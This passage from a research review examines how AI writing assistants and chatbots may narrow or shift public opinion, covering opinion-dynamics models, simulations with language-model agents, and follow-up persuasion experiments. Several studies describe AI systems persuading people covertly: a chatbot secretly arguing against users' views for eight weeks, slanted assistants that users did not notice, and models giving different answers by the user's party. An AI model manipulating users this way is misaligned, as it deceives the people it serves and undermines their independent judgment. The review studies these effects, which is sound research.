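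Knowledge could also shrink because people stop producing it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* describes a model in which people who work out what to do in their own situation also add a little to what everyone knows, and AI advice replaces some of that work. For example, a resident who has an assistant write their letter about the charge may never check the night bus timetable, and so may miss a problem that nobody else has mentioned.

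*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of this model, argues that the risk is real but that collapse would occur only under certain conditions. Whether it occurs depends on how sharply people cut their own effort when AI helps them, which the original paper does not measure. The model also assumes that AI cannot create general knowledge, which the appraisal argues is increasingly hard to defend.

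The models reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about people.

| Model and result | Key assumption | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Thejaswi and colleagues: differences shrink but survive | Preferences never change | Preferences that follow what people write |
| Acemoglu and colleagues: everyone reaches one belief | People give their original beliefs no lasting weight | Some stubbornness |
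| Qiu and colleagues: a false belief locks in | People mistake their own recycled beliefs for new evidence | Less trust in the assistant, or allowing for what it learned from its users |
| Peterson: rare knowledge disappears | AI leaves out the tails, and newcomers don't look beyond what they find | People who notice the value of rare ideas and seek them out |

### Signs of the loop in real use

Qiu and colleagues looked for this feedback loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI models on one website over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political or religious concepts in users' messages and checked whether its trend changed when the site switched to a new version of a model. The trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test.

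The other results were less consistent. Over the whole year, the variety of these concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, to rule out changes in who was using the site. Among these users, variety fell on all six measures after updates, but four of the declines could be due to chance.

Even a clear drop would not prove that the loop caused it. A new version may be better at some tasks, and that would change what people ask for even if its developer had never trained it on users' messages. The messages also show what people wanted to discuss, which is not necessarily what they believed. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and suggest randomized experiments.

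People can also resist a model's habits once they know about them. Geng and Trotta (2025) found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that "delve" and several other words became much rarer in the abstracts of scientific papers soon after researchers identified them in early 2024 as words ChatGPT overuses. "Significant", which ChatGPT also overuses, kept becoming more common. It is an ordinary word in scientific writing, so its overuse is harder to notice. A small shift in stance may persist for the same reason, since most people in the experiments with slanted assistants did not notice the slant.

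Nobody appears to have traced opinions all the way from assisted texts, to a new model trained on them, to the views of that model's users. Outside researchers would struggle to do so because they rarely know which texts a developer used for training.

### The price of monoculture

People who value variety may not cut back on a shared assistant even if it makes everyone's writing more alike. Thejaswi and colleagues used game theory to show why. In their game, writers choose how much to conform to a fixed assistant. Conforming makes their writing clearer and more polished, but takes it further from the style they prefer and makes it less distinctive.

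A writer's distinctiveness also depends on how other people write. When one writer moves towards the assistant's style, the difference between that writer and everyone else shrinks, so the others become less distinctive too, even those who refuse to use the assistant. The writer gets all the benefit of the added clarity but bears only part of the loss of distinctiveness.

In the simplest version, all writers care equally about these things. Let *b* be the weight they put on clarity, *a* the weight on keeping their preferred style and *θ* (theta) the weight on being distinctive. Each writer's best choice of conformity is

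(*b* − *θ*) / (*b* − *θ* + *a*)

The level that would be best for the group is

(*b* − 2*θ*) / (*b* − 2*θ* + *a*)

If the numerator of either fraction is negative, the best choice is not to conform at all. The group's formula counts *θ* twice because one writer's distinctiveness benefits the others combined as much as it benefits the writer.

Suppose *b* is 3 and the other two weights are 1. Writers choose a conformity of two-thirds, although they would all be better off at one-half. They keep a third of what sets their style apart from the assistant's instead of half. The researchers measure variety by squared distances, so the group would have (1/2)² / (1/3)², or 2.25 times as much variety at the level of conformity that is best for it. This ratio is called the price of monoculture. If *b* is 2, writers choose one-half even though the group would be best off if nobody conformed, and the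 ratio rises to 4. If nobody cares about being distinctive, *θ* is 0 and the ratio is 1, so conforming does no harm.

These formulas assume that writers differ from the assistant in unrelated ways. If two writers share the same quirks, one can become more distinctive when the other conforms to the assistant. The game also measures distinctiveness by the average distance from other writers, but a council that receives 99 similar letters and one different letter may well pay more attention to the different one.

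However, the game includes only writers' gains and losses. Readers such as the council also benefit from varied letters, so conforming could do more harm than the game accounts for. No one has measured the three weights for political writing. People probably care more about keeping their position than their style, but may not mind if an assistant replaces their reasons with more polished ones.

### What personalization would do to opinion

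Personalization could reduce this convergence. In the style model, it makes the final gap between writers 1 / (1 − *ρc*) times as large as it would be with a shared assistant, and full personalization restores their original differences. An assistant that learned each user's opinions in the same way would no longer pull everyone towards one neutral point.

The style model assumes that a personalized assistant copies its user faithfully, but British readers judged writers to be more extreme when AI had helped them. Suppose a fully personalized assistant learns its user's position but places it 10% further from the middle, and then learns from the resulting texts. Someone who prefers 0.80 would end up writing at 0.83 with a conformity of 0.5, and at 1.00 with a conformity of 0.8. A small exaggeration could therefore grow into an extreme position even if the user never encounters another person's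 opinion.

Qiu and colleagues warn that personalization would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. But their own formula suggests that personalization would make lock-in harder. With one user per assistant, lock-in requires the product of the two levels of trust to exceed 1, so at least one side has to trust the other more than itself. An assistant that always defers to its user might meet this condition if the user also trusts it.

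Personalization may matter more when the assistant takes a side. In simulations in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), personalization had comparatively little effect when the model stayed neutral and a larger effect when it agreed or disagreed with the user. A writing assistant usually argues for its user's position, so it is closer to the model that agrees.

Even without personalization, people could also end up with politically different assistants by choosing different companies. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude. If each company then trains its model on feedback from its own users, the models could diverge politically and attract even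 more distinct audiences.

To test the training step, Törnberg and colleagues made two copies of each of three open models. They trained one copy on simulated feedback that was 90% Democratic and the other on feedback that was 90% Republican. The two copies of each model then gave different answers to 12% to 41% of 160 new survey questions on which the parties disagree strongly. In every run, the answers differed on average in the expected political direction. The researchers chose the 90% split to make the effect visible, not to imitate a real company's users. With gentler training, the copies of two of the three models differed on fewer than 4% of the questions.

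A single model can also learn to give different people different answers. After training with feedback labeled by party, one of the three models changed its answer on 19% to 24% of questions when told the user belonged to the other party, while another did so on only 3% to 4%. Such a model might keep people from switching to rival assistants, but the political divide would be harder to see because it would exist only in private conversations.

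Personalization may also preserve users' positions better than their reasons, since the models that Kim and colleagues tested mostly gave different contributors on the same side the same supporting arguments. Assistants that know only which side their users are on could therefore preserve the disagreement between the two sides while making the arguments within each side more alike.

Developers could prevent separate models from drifting apart by pooling feedback. In a small test by Törnberg and colleagues, the share of questions on which two copies disagreed fell from 31.9% with separate feedback to 3.8% when both learned from the whole population. But pooling effectively gives everyone the same assistant again, which pulls them towards a common position. Someone must also decide how much each group's feedback counts. If a company uses whatever feedback it receives, the people who use the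 assistant most will have the most influence on what it suggests to everyone else.

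## How far can simulated populations stand in for real ones?

The models of networks and retraining use simulated populations, so their forecasts depend on assumptions about how people respond to one another. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions on small groups. Other researchers have replaced the equations with language models that simulate people, but language models have their own biases.

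### Tests on small groups

The Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which people average what they hear with their original opinion, has the longest record of tests on real people. According to *Countering Election Sway* (2025), Friedkin and Bullo wrote in 2017 that it was the only opinion dynamics model that researchers had examined in a consistent series of experiments with people.

*A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (Friedkin, Jia and Bullo, 2016) describes an experiment in which 30 groups of four students discussed 15 dilemmas. For each dilemma, students wrote down how confident someone should be, from 0% to 100%, before choosing a risky option with a high payoff over a safer one. They discussed it with their group for a median of 11 minutes and gave a final opinion. Each student then divided 100 points among the four group members, including themselves, to show how much each person had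 influenced them. The model used the starting opinions and these points to predict the final opinions. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.87 for final opinions and 0.81 for changes in opinion.

The match is more impressive because the researchers did not adjust the model to fit the results. But the students allocated their points after the discussion, so someone who had ended up close to another member's view could conclude that that member had influenced them. The points may therefore partly reflect the outcome the model was supposed to predict. A forecast for a social network would need the weights in advance.

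Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*. In groups of six, 861 online participants guessed how much of a picture was a certain color or how many objects it contained. Twice, they saw the others' guesses and could revise their own. The researchers tested their model on guesses they had not used to set it up. When they assumed that everyone gave the group's average the same typical weight, their prediction error was 31% lower for colors and 18% lower for objects than when they assumed that nobody changed their guess.

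Some participants also unknowingly saw the same picture twice, and both times other people's guesses were the same distance from their own. They often revised their guess differently the second time. This inconsistency accounted for more than two-thirds of the model's remaining error, so simple averaging captured much of what was predictable.

### Stubborn or just slow?

In the network model, an assistant's bias can grow only if people give less than half the weight to their original opinion. People in these experiments often seem to have given it more than half. The students kept an average of about 64 of the 100 points for themselves, and most of the online participants moved less than halfway to their group's average. In an experiment in *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, people kept their answer in almost 60% of cases after seeing a different one.

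These results do not rule out amplification, because a short experiment can hardly distinguish stubborn people from people who change slowly. Suppose people in the imaginary town give other people's posts 30% weight. The remaining 70% could go to their original opinion, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, or to their current opinion, which may already have moved. As before, the average opinion starts at 0.45 and the assistant moves every text a tenth of the way to 0.7.

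| Time | 70% on the original opinion | 70% on the current opinion |
|---|---|---|
| After one round | 0.458 | 0.458 |
| After three rounds | 0.460 | 0.472 |
| In the long run | 0.460 | 0.700 |

After three rounds, the two towns' averages differ by about one point out of 100. In the long run, one town's average barely moves, while the other's reaches the assistant's neutral point.

The guessing experiment gives some evidence that people are stubborn. The median distance from the group's average fell by 24% after people first saw the other guesses, but by only 16% after the second time. If influence kept weakening like this, the groups might never agree, but three rounds are too few to tell whether it would.

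Stubbornness can also change within hours. Students whose opinions had carried more weight in earlier discussions were less open to influence in later ones. A model that gives each person a fixed level of stubbornness leaves this out.

### What a good fit leaves open

Rules that fit the same experiment can make different long-term predictions. *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* (Denton, Feldman and Johannemann, 2026) compares averaging with a rule under which people tend to copy an opinion from a popular cluster. If five people say 0 and five say 100, averaging gives 50, which nobody believes, while the cluster rule gives something close to 0 or 100.

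Denton and colleagues tested the rules on two earlier experiments, with 719 and 702 participants, in which people estimated the correlation in a scatter plot and could see up to three other estimates. The cluster rule fit the data better in all five conditions where people saw others' answers, by the most standard of three measures, though another measure gave less clear results. They then simulated 100 people for 1,000 rounds. Under the cluster rule, the average opinion often moved away from the middle sooner than under averaging, and people stayed more divided.

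A good fit does not prove that people influenced one another, either. *Inferring models of opinion dynamics from aggregated jury data* explains jury votes with a model in which jurors follow the majority and grow more stubborn, but it notes that some juries may have been nearly unanimous because the case was clear. Similarly, if a whole town turns against a charge on drivers, people may have copied their neighbors, or they may all have read the same report about its cost.

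The tasks matter too. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues left out political and religious questions so that they could pay people for accurate answers. Someone who readily accepts that they miscounted the objects in a picture may not change their mind about the death penalty.

Researchers nevertheless apply these models to whole countries. *Social Interactions for Sustainable Food Choices*, for example, uses a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model to study meat eating in the United Kingdom. Over years, people react to news and change whom they listen to, and younger people replace those who die. Experiments that put a handful of people in each group for minutes or hours cannot show how much these changes matter.

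### When people ignore distant views

Bounded-confidence models assume that people listen only to opinions within a certain distance of their own, called the threshold. In the simplest version, everyone moves to the average of the opinions within their threshold. As *Rationality* explains, nobody moves if the threshold is zero, a low threshold allows many stable patterns of disagreement, and the highest threshold leads to agreement.

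If people ignore views beyond a threshold of 46 points from their own, two equally large camps, with opponents at 26 and supporters at 74 on a scale from 0 to 100, don't influence each other and stay where they are. If an assistant pulls every text a tenth of the way to 50, the supporters' posts appear at 71.6, which is 45.6 points from the opponents' view and just within the threshold. The opponents' posts also come within the supporters' threshold, so both camps move to 50 in a single round. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, such a small edit would change the gap only slightly.

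An assistant that exaggerates opinions could instead keep camps apart. Without it, camps at 28 and 72 are close enough to listen to each other and merge. If the assistant moves every text 10% further from 50, their posts appear at 25.8 and 74.2, just outside the other camp's threshold, and the camps don't merge. If people behave like this, a small bias could have no effect for years and then suddenly have a large one.

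However, the evidence for a strict threshold is weak. Denton and colleagues point out that people in many experiments abandoned their own answer when everyone else's was very different. *How does public opinion become extreme?* adds that bounded-confidence models produce opinion distributions with breaks, which do not fit its poll data. People might still ignore distant views more in politics than when estimating quantities, so it makes sense to test a forecast with and without a threshold.

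### When language models play the people

In a newer kind of simulation, a copy of a language model, called an agent, represents each person. Each agent receives a starting opinion and sometimes a short character description. Agents read and write text, so they could respond to the arguments and wording an assistant adds, whereas an equation reduces these to a number. But agents' opinions may not change for the same reasons as people's.

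In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) compared two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. In each simulation, 100 agents debated whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. In the main comparison, half began by strongly agreeing and half by strongly disagreeing. The researchers used five networks, ranging from one with links only between the camps to one with links only within them. In each of 100 rounds, every agent heard an argument from a random neighbor. An agent that accepted the argument moved one step closer to the neighbor's opinion on a seven-point scale, and an agent that rejected it moved one step away.

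Llama agents left the extremes and mostly shifted towards agreeing that it was the same ship, except in the network without links between the camps. They did not all reach the same opinion. When only 10 of the 100 agents started out agreeing and all links ran between the camps, "agree" still became the most common view. Gemma agents kept their original even split in all five networks. They changed their opinions only when the researchers also told them how opinions were distributed among their neighbors.

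The study used one topic and one network for each mix of links, and its instructions were confusing. Agents could choose to "IGNORE" their original opinion, but the program counted this as keeping it. Still, both models received the same instructions and networks, so the gap between them must come from the models.

### A pull without an assistant

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, June 2026) measured this kind of pull in groups of 30 agents that posted about climate change, vaccines or gun control. The agents were copies of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, and the researchers placed them in random networks of three types, including some with separate communities. Before each post, an agent saw up to ten of its neighbors' posts. Another program scored the stance of every post from −1 to 1.

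The researchers fitted several opinion dynamics models to the scores. The Friedkin-Johnsen model did hardly better than plain averaging. Adding a pull towards one fixed opinion, which depended on the language model and the topic, cut the error in predicting the average opinion by up to 88%. The agents' current opinions had most of the weight, but that weight affects only how fast their opinions change. Their starting opinions never had a weight above 0.04, and made up at most about 12% of the weight left after excluding current opinions. That is much less than the students' 64 points would suggest for people.

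The fixed pull has the same mathematical form as the unseen neighbor that represents an assistant in the network model. A group of Llama agents discussing climate change that starts at an average of 0 would settle at about 0.63, according to the fitted numbers, if influence is balanced. A researcher who saw this shift in a simulation with a writing assistant could easily attribute it to the assistant, although the Llama discussions had none.

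Some of the pull may come from the scoring. When members of the team rated 100 Llama posts about climate change, their ratings matched the program's scores only moderately well, and the scores were less reliable for skeptical posts. The pull also depends on the setup. Gemma 3 4B barely moved in the ship debate but showed a clear pull in these discussions, so a researcher cannot measure a model's pull once and subtract it from every later simulation.

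### Does discussion cause the change?

Both studies used small models, but stronger ones also differ. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) compared six commercial models. Groups of ten agents discussed electric car subsidies for 20 rounds, with every agent hearing all the others, and answered the same six survey questions after each round. Other groups answered the questions without discussion. Opinions in all groups started with a spread of 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1.

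| Model playing the people | Final spread with discussion | Final spread without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Claude Opus 5 agents converged about as much when they just kept answering the survey as when they held discussions, so looking only at the discussions would wrongly suggest that debate had brought them together. GPT-4.1 agents moved apart when left alone, and discussion kept them from doing so.

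Giving the agents firmer characters removed part of this problem. Without discussion, all agents from the five models tested stayed on their assigned side. With discussion, all GPT-4.1 agents still did, but only 60% of Claude Opus 5 agents did. The six models also ranked similarly when they discussed a four-day working week. Each condition had only three to five runs, but the differences between models were large. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues conclude that researchers must report which model they used and should ideally try several.

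In the lock-in simulation by Qiu and colleagues, 100 copies of one model drifted to an extreme. Repeating it with other models, and without the authority the copies consulted, would show how much of the drift came from the feedback loop. The network simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues avoid this uncertainty because they model people with equations and use the language model only to edit posts. Their weak point is the choice of equation and of how stubborn the simulated people are.

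### How to validate a simulation

Probine and colleagues caution against substituting simulated agents for people without independent validation. Researchers can first run the simulation with and without the assistant, using several models to play the people. If the assistant's effect changes direction when the model changes, the simulation provides little evidence about people. Subtracting the result without an assistant does not always isolate the assistant's effect, because agents that have already drifted close to one end of the scale have little room left to move.

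A stronger test would use a panel, a group of people who answer the same survey repeatedly. Several thousand people would report their opinions every month for a year and share which posts they read, with each person randomly assigned to use an assistant or go without one. Researchers would set up the simulation with the first six months of data and publish its predictions for the rest before looking at the results. Those predictions should be more accurate than assuming that nobody's opinion changes or that recent trends continue. The simulation should also predict the spread of opinion and the difference between people with and without an assistant, because it can get the overall average right and still be wrong about the assistant's effect. Asking some people the same questions twice within a few days would show how much of the variation in their answers no model could predict.

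Researchers could also test whether a simulation reproduces a known historical change, such as the rise in American support for same-sex marriage. Agents based on a language model would need to predict a change that happened after the model's training ended, because the training data probably includes the outcome of earlier ones. Simulations based on equations avoid this problem, but researchers can make them match almost any single curve by adjusting enough parameters. A fairer test would fix those parameters in advance and include issues on which opinion hardly moved.

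## Do the effects last and add up outside the laboratory?

Nobody appears to have followed users of a slanted writing assistant for even a few weeks. The experiments on latent persuasion measured opinions within minutes of a single writing task, and Dolan notes that it is still unclear whether the shift in opinion lasts or grows with repeated use. The closest evidence on political opinions comes from studies of chatbots, which people talk to rather than write with.

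Two studies followed people writing with AI for longer, but neither tracked their opinions. Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, analyzed 2,988 cases in which 283 Estonian students got AI feedback on an essay. The students mostly found it helpful, though about a tenth did not, and this became more common towards the end of the semester. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) asked people to use an assistant for at least four substantial writing sessions in a week and keep a diary. In *Long-term Measurements*, a review of long-term research on people and AI, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe trials of three to twelve weeks on loneliness, companionship and dependence, but point out that work on persuasion has focused on what happens within a session.

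*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports a small experiment on whether an assistant's effects last after people stop using it. Over seven days, 61 college students worked on creative tasks, some with ChatGPT and some alone. The students with ChatGPT did better while they had it, but not when they had to work without it on the seventh and thirtieth days. Their ideas also became more alike, and stayed that way after they stopped using it. The tasks were not political, so the experiment doesn't show whether assistants affect which side people take, but it suggests that people's ideas could remain less varied after they stop using an assistant.

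### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The longest experiment on AI and political opinion ran for eight weeks. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

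Eight weeks of covert arguing moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

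An effect of 0.034 standard deviations is hard to tell apart from zero. If the three groups were equally large and people's answers before and after had a correlation of 0.7, the margin of error would be roughly 0.06 either way, so the true shift could be zero or nearly 0.1.

The average may also be small because the policy rarely came up. The covert chatbot could argue only when it did, and many people may rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. If the policy came up for only one person in ten, and the average covers everyone in the group, the shift among those people would be about 0.34, almost as large as after an open conversation. If it came up for everyone, covert arguing hardly works. Which explanation is right makes little difference to a chatbot's influence on the whole population, but it matters a great deal for writing assistants, because someone who asks for help with a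 letter about a policy has already raised the topic.

The chatbot also argued against its users, while a writing assistant continues their sentences. In the 2023 experiment, attitudes moved by about 0.2 standard deviations after one short session with slanted suggestions, several times as much as after eight weeks with the covert chatbot. But everyone in the 2023 experiment had to write about the topic and answered the survey straight afterwards.

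### What is left after a month

Several research teams have followed up with people weeks after a persuasive conversation with a chatbot. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. People talked with a model that argued for one of the leading candidates. The conversations lasted about six minutes, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study by Vargiu and Nai, puts the shift in opinion at around 2 to 3 points out of 100 and reports that roughly a third of it remained a month later.

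The conversations also changed how people said they would vote. In the United States, people were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose Harris after a conversation favoring her than after one favoring Trump. In Canada and Poland, the corresponding differences were between 6 and 10 points. These figures measure stated intentions rather than actual votes, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

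Other experiments on policy questions have found similar or greater persistence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a model argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college tuition that states charge their residents. On a five-point scale averaged over three questions, support rose by 0.363 points at first and was still 0.206 points higher after five weeks, or 57% of the original shift. The share of people who supported the tuition policy rose by about 13 percentage points at first and was still about 5 points higher after five weeks. By that measure, the fraction of the effect that lasted was closer to what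 the other studies found.

Some participants in that experiment watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. The video's effect fell from 0.349 to 0.196 points, almost exactly as the chatbot's did. AI persuasion therefore doesn't seem to fade unusually quickly or slowly.

In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people talked with GPT-4, which tried to strengthen their view, tried to weaken it, or avoided politics. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days but did not make anyone more confident. If writing assistants worked the same way, one that supported its user's existing opinion would change the text without making the user more confident. However, people may convince themselves more by writing an argument than by hearing a chatbot agree with them.

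*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) found effects that had mostly disappeared by a follow-up survey at least four weeks later. In the experiment, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. People who talked with an agreeing opponent or a disagreeing ally became less hostile to the other party relative to their own, and saw less distance between the parties on the issue. Their own positions did not change. In the follow-up, which 82% of participants answered, the only remaining effect was that people who had talked with a disagreeing ally still thought their own party was further from their view, by 3.9 points compared with 5.4 right after the conversation. Talking with one chatbot thus had a lasting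 effect on what people thought their whole party believed.

We can't tell from these chats how quickly the effect of a suggested sentence fades. A chatbot persuades largely by supplying evidence. When Lin and colleagues told the model in their Canadian experiment to avoid facts, its effect on people's intention to vote for Pierre Poilievre fell from 7.2 to 2.5 percentage points. An autocomplete suggestion of two dozen words has little room for facts. Its effect could fade faster because people have less to remember, or it could fade more slowly because they develop the argument in their own words.

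There may also be no effect to last when nobody has told the model to take a side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which ordinary political conversations had no detectable effect, even immediately afterward.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

People in persuasion experiments have agreed to take part, usually for pay, and in most experiments everyone assigned a message receives it. Outside the laboratory, a message has to reach people before it can persuade them. The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, in which people receive a message and then accept or reject it. A message's effect on a population is the share of people who receive it multiplied by the average shift among them.

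Chen and colleagues tested how many people a campaign could reach in practice. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If each of these conversations raised support for a policy by 5 points in the long run, support among everyone who saw the advertisement would rise by 0.04 points.

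Experiments can exaggerate acceptance too, since participants know they should pay attention. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a persuasive video's effect would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers couldn't skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The study estimated that each additional vote would cost $48 to $74 with chatbots and $100 with video advertisements, but the advertisement figure is based on the lowest answer, 1%. With the median answer, it would be about $7, far less than the cost with chatbots.

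Models have since become more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, which earlier models had only matched. But better arguments don't reach people who never start the conversation, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive.

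*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI persuasion worked outside experiments, its effects should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. This is a good argument against very large effects, but a weaker one against a shift of one or two points, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in public opinion.

Writing assistants avoid much of the difficulty of reaching people because users attend to them as part of writing, whereas a campaign has to buy attention. Someone who opens a word processor to write to the council about a charge on drivers has not agreed to a political conversation, but the assistant's suggestions appear anyway. Bhat and colleagues found that reading and judging suggestions becomes a central part of writing.

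The person still has to be writing about the issue, and most people seldom write about any particular public question. Suppose 40% of a town's residents use an assistant, and a tenth of those write something about the charge in a given year, so that only 4% of the town receives suggestions about it. If the suggestions shift those people's beliefs by 0.2 standard deviations, the direct effect on the town's average is only 0.008 standard deviations, even if the shift doesn't fade. The effect on expressed opinion could be much larger, because the 4% write the letters and posts that everyone else reads.

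A writer can accept a sentence for a letter without accepting the opinion in it. The writers studied by Röttger and colleagues left most AI paragraphs unchanged, which shows how easily AI-assisted text ends up in the finished letter, but not how many of the writers came to believe it.

### When small shifts add up

Even a very small shift could matter if people kept most of it until the next one. Suppose each session with an assistant moves an attitude by *e*, and a share *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next session. After *n* sessions, the total is

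*e* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

As the sessions continue, this approaches *e* / (1 − *r*). The table shows the result for an *e* of 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of the immediate shift in the 2023 experiment. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured *e* or *r* for a writing assistant in daily use.

| Share surviving to the next session | After 10 sessions | After 50 sessions | Long-run total |
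|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 0.19 | 0.79 | 2.00 |

If each push is equally small, the long-run total is ten times as large when 95% of the effect survives until the next push as when half does. If opinions follow a bell curve, shifting everyone by 0.04 standard deviations would turn a 50–50 split into about 52–48, while shifting everyone by 0.40 would turn it into about 66–34. How much of the effect persists therefore determines whether an assistant with a weak effect barely changes public opinion or changes it considerably.

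How much of the effect remains depends on the time between sessions. The follow-up studies of chatbots give a rough estimate, if the effects of suggestions fade like those of conversations and at a steady rate. The next table gives the long-run total for the same *e*, using the persistence from the election study and the higher persistence from the tuition study.

| How often the person writes about the issue | A third left after a month | 57% left after five weeks |
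|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Once a week | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Every day | 0.56 | 1.25 |

For someone who writes about an issue once a month, the total stays small, about one and a half to two and a half times the effect of one session. Large totals require almost daily writing on the same issue, which is normal for campaigners, columnists and political staff but not for most other people. The daily figures are also probably too high, because the formula gives the hundredth session the same effect as the first. By then the writer has seen the arguments for a policy before, and someone who already agrees with the assistant has little further to move.

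The formula could also underestimate the total, because the effect may not fade steadily. Suppose two-thirds of each shift disappears within a week and the rest never fades. A third would be left after a month, as in the election study, so a single follow-up survey at that point couldn't distinguish this pattern from steady fading. But someone who wrote about the issue every week would have shifted by about 0.35 standard deviations after 50 weeks, compared with 0.09 if the effect faded steadily.

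The same formula helps interpret the eight-week experiment. If the policy came up once a week and a third of each shift survived a month, a final shift of 0.034 would mean that each conversation added about 0.009. Continuing the weekly conversations indefinitely would raise the total only to 0.039, so a longer trial would find little more. If the policy came up only once in the eight weeks, the experiment would provide almost no evidence about whether the effects add up.

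### What could cancel the effect

An assistant is only one of many influences on a person's opinion. News reports, friends, party leaders and other AI systems may push in the opposite direction, and some of these influences are much stronger than 0.02 standard deviations. But an assistant can still affect opinion when other influences offset it. Suppose news coverage moves people against the charge on drivers by 0.02 standard deviations a week, and an assistant moves them towards it by the same amount. A poll would show no change, but without the assistant, opinion would have moved against the charge.

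An opposing influence reduces the assistant's effect only if it responds to the assistant or makes people lose more of each shift. Friends could make people lose more of each shift, which would lower *r* in the formula. Someone who favors the charge slightly more after writing a letter, then spends the evening with friends who oppose it, may return to their old opinion before they next write.

Direct corrections can work well. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The model could weaken or strengthen belief in the theory, but later corrections reversed the increase. Fact-checkers can respond to a false claim in a conspiracy theory, but they have no false claim to refute when an assistant suggests true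 arguments for one side more often than for the other.

Participants in that study also wrote mock social media posts. The chatbot's arguments for the conspiracy changed what people believed but had little effect on what they posted. In the 2023 writing experiment, by contrast, the opinions in people's posts shifted more than the opinions they held. An assistant that works on the text itself may therefore spread a view to other people in a way that a persuasive chatbot does not.

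Partisan cues could also weaken an assistant's influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to persuade people of the consensus among economists over three rounds of conversation, and it was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. Most people who used slanted writing assistants did not notice the bias, and warning them did not help. A lasting public reputation might have more effect than a warning before a single task, because people who came to see an assistant as aligned with the other party could read its suggestions more critically or stop using it.

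Switching to a rival would probably cancel little, though, because today's models have largely similar biases.

In traditional media, a slanted source can have a lasting effect despite these competing influences. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) notes that repetition strongly affects audiences' perceptions, and that recent long-term studies support the idea that media slowly influence attitudes and behavior. It cites Foos and Bischof's 2021 study of the *Sun*, a British tabloid hostile to the European Union. Many people in Merseyside, the area around Liverpool, boycotted the paper after its coverage of the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster. Over the following decades, attitudes to the EU became more favorable there than in comparable areas. The change came mainly from working-class voters who had stopped reading the paper and from people who grew up during the boycott.

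Unlike an ordinary writing assistant, a newspaper takes a side openly and returns to the same subject for years. But the *Sun*'s influence could be measured only because one area stopped reading it while others continued. Otherwise, its effect would have been much harder to separate from everything else that changed over those decades.

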